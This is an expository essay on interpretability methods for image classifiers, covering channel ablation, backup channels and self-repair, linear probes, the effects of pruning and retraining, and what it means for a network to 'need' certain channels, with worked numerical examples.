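Channels in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one doesn't change the output of another. Channels in later layers receive altered input and can compensate for the removal, even though their weights stay fixed. Researchers who study language models call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described one form of it in 2023 as the Hydra effect.

In a hypothetical classifier, a main channel $m$ outputs 3 on a black widow photograph. A backup channel $b$ in a later layer outputs $\max(0,\,x-m)$, where $x$ is a weaker spider signal with the value 2. The black widow logit is $m+b$, and the highest rival logit is 1.5.

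| Channel removed | $m$ | $b$ | Black widow logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | right |
| $b$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | right |
| $m$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | right |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

The main channel $m$ supplies the whole logit of 3, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1, because the backup channel $b$ then supplies 2. Removing $b$ from the intact network leaves the logit unchanged, because $b$ is inactive while $m$ is present. Neither removal would change class accuracy.

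*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups in language models by removing the main circuit, the group of components that normally performs the task, and then searching again for components that matter. In the example, removing $b$ causes a drop of 0 while $m$ is intact and 2 once $m$ is gone, which shows that $b$ is a backup.

Removing a channel completely still doesn't show how its backup responds. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a deletion gives only one point, which can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input. Suppose $b$ were $\tfrac{2}{3}(3-m)$ on this photograph instead. The logit would again be 3 with $m$ intact and 2 without it. Turning $m$ down to half would distinguish the two backups, because the logit would be 2.5 with this one and 2 with the one that switches on at a threshold.

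These studies concern language models and don't show how often image classifiers compensate. Veit and colleagues could remove whole blocks from residual networks with little loss, but the skip connections may explain that. One could test for compensation in ResNet-50 by removing the black widow class's channels in one block and recalculating the contributions in every later block. Later channels that then contribute more to the black widow logit are possible backups, and removing them too would show whether they were maintaining accuracy.

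### What a new classifier can still read

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's outputs while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe has the same form as the final layer of ResNet-50, but with new weights $w'$ and constants $b'$:

$$z'_t=b'_t+\sum_{c\in K}w'_{t,c}\,a_c$$

Here $K$ contains the channels that remain. If a probe trained after the removal recognises black widows well, the remaining channels still hold the information needed to recognise them, and the original network's accuracy dropped for some reason other than the loss of that information.

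In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with ablation on the same groups of units. They worked mainly with AlexNet, using 2,500 ImageNet validation photographs from 50 classes. For each class, they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups by how much more strongly each unit responded to that class than to others and by how active it was on average. They trained a probe on each group, then set the same group to zero in the network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the ranking of all classes.

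Probes were most accurate for groups of units that strongly preferred either the target class or other classes. Yet removing the units that preferred other classes did not affect how well the network identified the target. Removing the group that was both most selective for the target class and most active generally did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", a small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

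VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101 gave a similar result on eight classes, although in the last two networks other groups mattered as well.

Some of this mismatch arises because zeroing a unit has little effect when its output is already near zero. A unit that responds to most things but not to bookcases may already be close to zero on a bookcase photograph, so zeroing it there changes almost nothing. A probe can still use that unit by giving it a negative weight for "bookcase". A probe can also use weakly active units. If a unit outputs 0.03 on bookcases and 0 on everything else, the probe can multiply that output by 100, while the network may give it a small weight, so that it barely affects the network's output.

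The ranking measure also makes it hard to tell how much the damage lowers class accuracy. An image becomes misclassified when its correct class falls from first place to second, and a further fall to three hundredth doesn't affect accuracy. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that an accurate probe is a poor way to identify the units the network relies on.

### Keeping a tenth of the channels

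A linear probe can classify images almost as accurately from a small part of a layer as from the whole layer. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, trained a probe on some of the channels in the final layer of ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network. With 90% of the channels removed, accuracy fell from 88.23% to 87.50% on CIFAR-100, from 91.75% to 91.36% on photographs of dog breeds, and from 94.39% to 93.46% on pet breeds.

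Shu chose the channels one at a time, taking the one whose output varied most in ways the channels already chosen couldn't predict. This avoids choosing near-copies. But the choice mattered little until very few channels were left. With 98% of channels removed, the chosen channels gave 82.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while 50 random selections averaged 80.72%.

The final layer has 1,024 channels, so removing 98% leaves 21 to separate 100 classes. In principle, two channels could be enough if the classes' average outputs lay at different points round a circle. The probe could then give each class weights that point towards its own average, and that class would score highest near it. Real images scatter around their class average, so a probe with only two channels would confuse neighbouring classes, while 21 channels leave far more room to separate them.

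A new classifier can recognise most images from randomly chosen channels, even though these can't be "the channels for" any class. Shu also removed channels without training a new classifier, and in that test it clearly mattered which ones he removed. He ranked the channels by how strongly their reconstructions of one Birman cat concentrated on its tail, then removed 70% of them. The average probability of "Birman" on test photographs of that breed was 0.61 when he removed the tail channels first, 0.88 when he removed them last, and 0.83 when he removed channels at random. He tested only Birmans, so the result doesn't show that the tail channels are specific to that breed.

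### Why a probe doesn't show what the network uses

In the earlier example, a channel detects black widows almost perfectly but has a weight of zero for every class. The network doesn't use this channel, but a probe trained on it alone would still recognise nearly every black widow, because training the probe supplies the weight that the network lacks.

Using the original classifier and a probe together tells us more than either does alone. After a removal in the last block, where the network's own classifier is also linear, the results have these meanings:

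| Original classifier | Newly trained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The remaining channels hold too little linear information about the class |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The information remains, but the original weights don't extract it |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Neither classifier needs the removed channels |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | The probe has probably overfitted or trained badly |

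The last row indicates a fault because the probe could have learned the original weights. In an earlier block, the same result could be genuine. Suppose exactly one of two channels is active for black widows, while both or neither are active for other images. No weighted sum of the two channels separates these cases, but later layers with ReLUs can. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone from a middle layer. For a fairer comparison, the researcher can retrain all the later layers, or at least compare the probe with one trained on the intact layer.

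A linear probe's training accuracy can also be misleading. When there are more channels than training photographs, the probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so it should be judged only on new photographs. ImageNet's training set is large enough for this test. For ResNet-50, a researcher would run the training photographs through the network once, store the 2,048 averages for each, and train probes with and without the black widow channels. Shu's results suggest that the probe without them would do nearly as well, although separating 1,000 classes is harder than separating 100.

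### Training networks without selective channels

Training a probe leaves the layers that feed it unchanged, including anything they learned because the removed channels were present during the original training. Testing whether a network has to develop a certain kind of channel therefore requires changing how the network is trained.

Leavitt and Morcos did this in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added the average class selectivity of the network's channels, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

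$$\text{loss}=-\sum_t y_t\log\hat y_t-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual measure of error, where $y_t$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_t$ is the predicted probability. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective channels, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards them. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy got increasingly worse only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. The later published version of *Selectivity considered harmful* reports an accuracy gain of about 1 percentage point for ResNet-50 on the same data. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength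 tested, to about 25% in ResNet-18 at the highest strength.

Even with an average selectivity index of 0.22, almost a quarter of the channels could have an index of 0.9 if the rest were at zero. The results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 are more conclusive, because average selectivity fell by a factor of about 20, to roughly 0.01, while accuracy dropped by only 2 points. With an average that low, hardly more than 1% of the channels in an average layer could reach 0.9.

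Networks can classify images using weakly selective channels because small differences in activation add up. Suppose each channel averages 1.2 on black widows and 1.0 on other images, a selectivity index of about 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. One channel separates the two groups by 0.4 standard deviations. If the channels vary independently, the sum of 100 of them separates the groups by 4 standard deviations.

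The penalised networks might have moved their selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Those layers kept class-selective combinations even when they had few class-selective channels.

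That exception limits what the experiment implies for black widows. The experiment shows that a classifier can perform well without channels that each respond to one class. A network with only unselective channels could still rely on a particular set of 20 of them for black widows, and measuring overall accuracy would not reveal this.

### Retraining after a removal

A researcher can also remove part of a network and train the rest for a while longer, which is a middle option between training a probe and training from scratch. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* does this with individual weights, which it calls neurons. A filter contains many weights, so removing one is a much smaller change than removing a channel.

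The study sorted the weights of LeNet (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by size and divided them into ten equal groups. It set one group to zero, held it there, and retrained the other weights for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or Mini-ImageNet. The ResNets recovered from losing any group except the largest 10% of weights. Within that group, removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused the lasting damage, and the ResNets recovered almost fully when other parts were removed.

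The size of the lasting damage is unclear. The paper's abstract reports accuracy 10% to 20% below the original, but its detailed results describe both ResNets at about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. It gives no estimates of variation between runs. The study suggests that removing the largest weights may have reduced the networks' capacity too much. A shortage of trainable weights can't be the whole reason, since the same number remained to be trained whichever group was removed.

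Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. Its learned scales usually start at 1, far above most filter weights, and ResNet-50 has 26,560 of them, about 0.1% of its parameters. The paper describes ranking only filter weights. If the ranking also included these scales, removing the top 0.1% would hold almost every channel at a constant, and the network would give every image the same label. Retraining couldn't fix that while the scales stayed at zero. This would also be consistent with LeNet staying above chance, since it has no batch normalisation in its usual form. Retraining the same reduced network from random weights, with the scales left in place, would test whether the missing weights are irreplaceable.

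Recovery also depends on how long the retraining lasts. Safaai and colleagues removed half the channels from a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With their best method of choosing channels, accuracy was 21.5% after 50 batches of further training and 45.9% after 200. A network's failure to recover after brief retraining is therefore weak evidence that it needs the removed channels.

Retraining makes the choice of which channels to remove less important, much as training a new probe does. In the same study's tests on CIFAR-100, the experimenters retrained each pruned network for up to 200 batches. Averaged over a range of removal sizes, ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 0.61 with random removal, 0.61 with the best ranking by task relevance, and 0.67 with the best ranking by replaceability. In VGG-16, random removal did better than both rankings.

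Training can also change how many channels can stand in for a removed one. When Safaai and colleagues penalised overlap between channels while training ResNet-18, the overlap fell by 67% and accuracy hardly changed, going from 77.36% to 77.48%. They trained only one network at each setting, so the small gain is not evidence of an improvement. But the result suggests that how well a layer's channels can replace one another depends partly on how the network was trained, and that two equally accurate classifiers may react quite differently to the same kind of removal.

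### Three meanings of "needs"

Saying that a network needs certain channels to recognise black widows can therefore mean three different things. Here $h_K$ denotes the layer's outputs with only the channels in $K$ intact, $g$ the later layers as trained, and $A$ balanced accuracy on the class.

| What needs the channels | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The network as it stands | $A(g\circ h_K)<\theta$ | Remove the channels and change nothing else |
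| Any readout of the layer | $\max_{g'}A(g'\circ h_K)<\theta$ | Remove them and train new later layers $g'$ |
| Any network trained for the task | $\max_{f\in F}A(f)<\theta$ | Train networks $f$ that lack such channels |

The last claim must be about a kind of channel, because channel 369 in one network has no counterpart in another. $F$ is the set of all networks without channels of that kind.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. The original later layers are one possible readout, so if every readout fails, the original network fails too. A network that has lost all its channels of a certain kind and gained a new readout belongs to $F$, so if every network in $F$ fails, that one does too. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. Suppose accuracy on black widows falls from 80% to 10% after a removal, but a new readout brings it back to 75%. The original network then needs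 the removed channels, even though a new readout can do nearly as well without them.

One successful readout, or one successful network in $F$, is enough to refute the corresponding claim. A failure is much weaker evidence, because another readout or a longer training run might have worked. Leavitt and Morcos could therefore show that accurate networks don't need highly selective channels. But the networks that failed to recover from losing their largest weights don't show that recovery is impossible.

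"Sufficient" has the same two meanings, but the implication between them is reversed. Channels that pass a preservation test are enough for the original later layers, and so for at least one readout. Channels that support a good probe may still fail a preservation test. A new classifier got 80.72% on CIFAR-100 using the 21 random ConvNeXt channels, but this result doesn't show what the original classifier would do with them.
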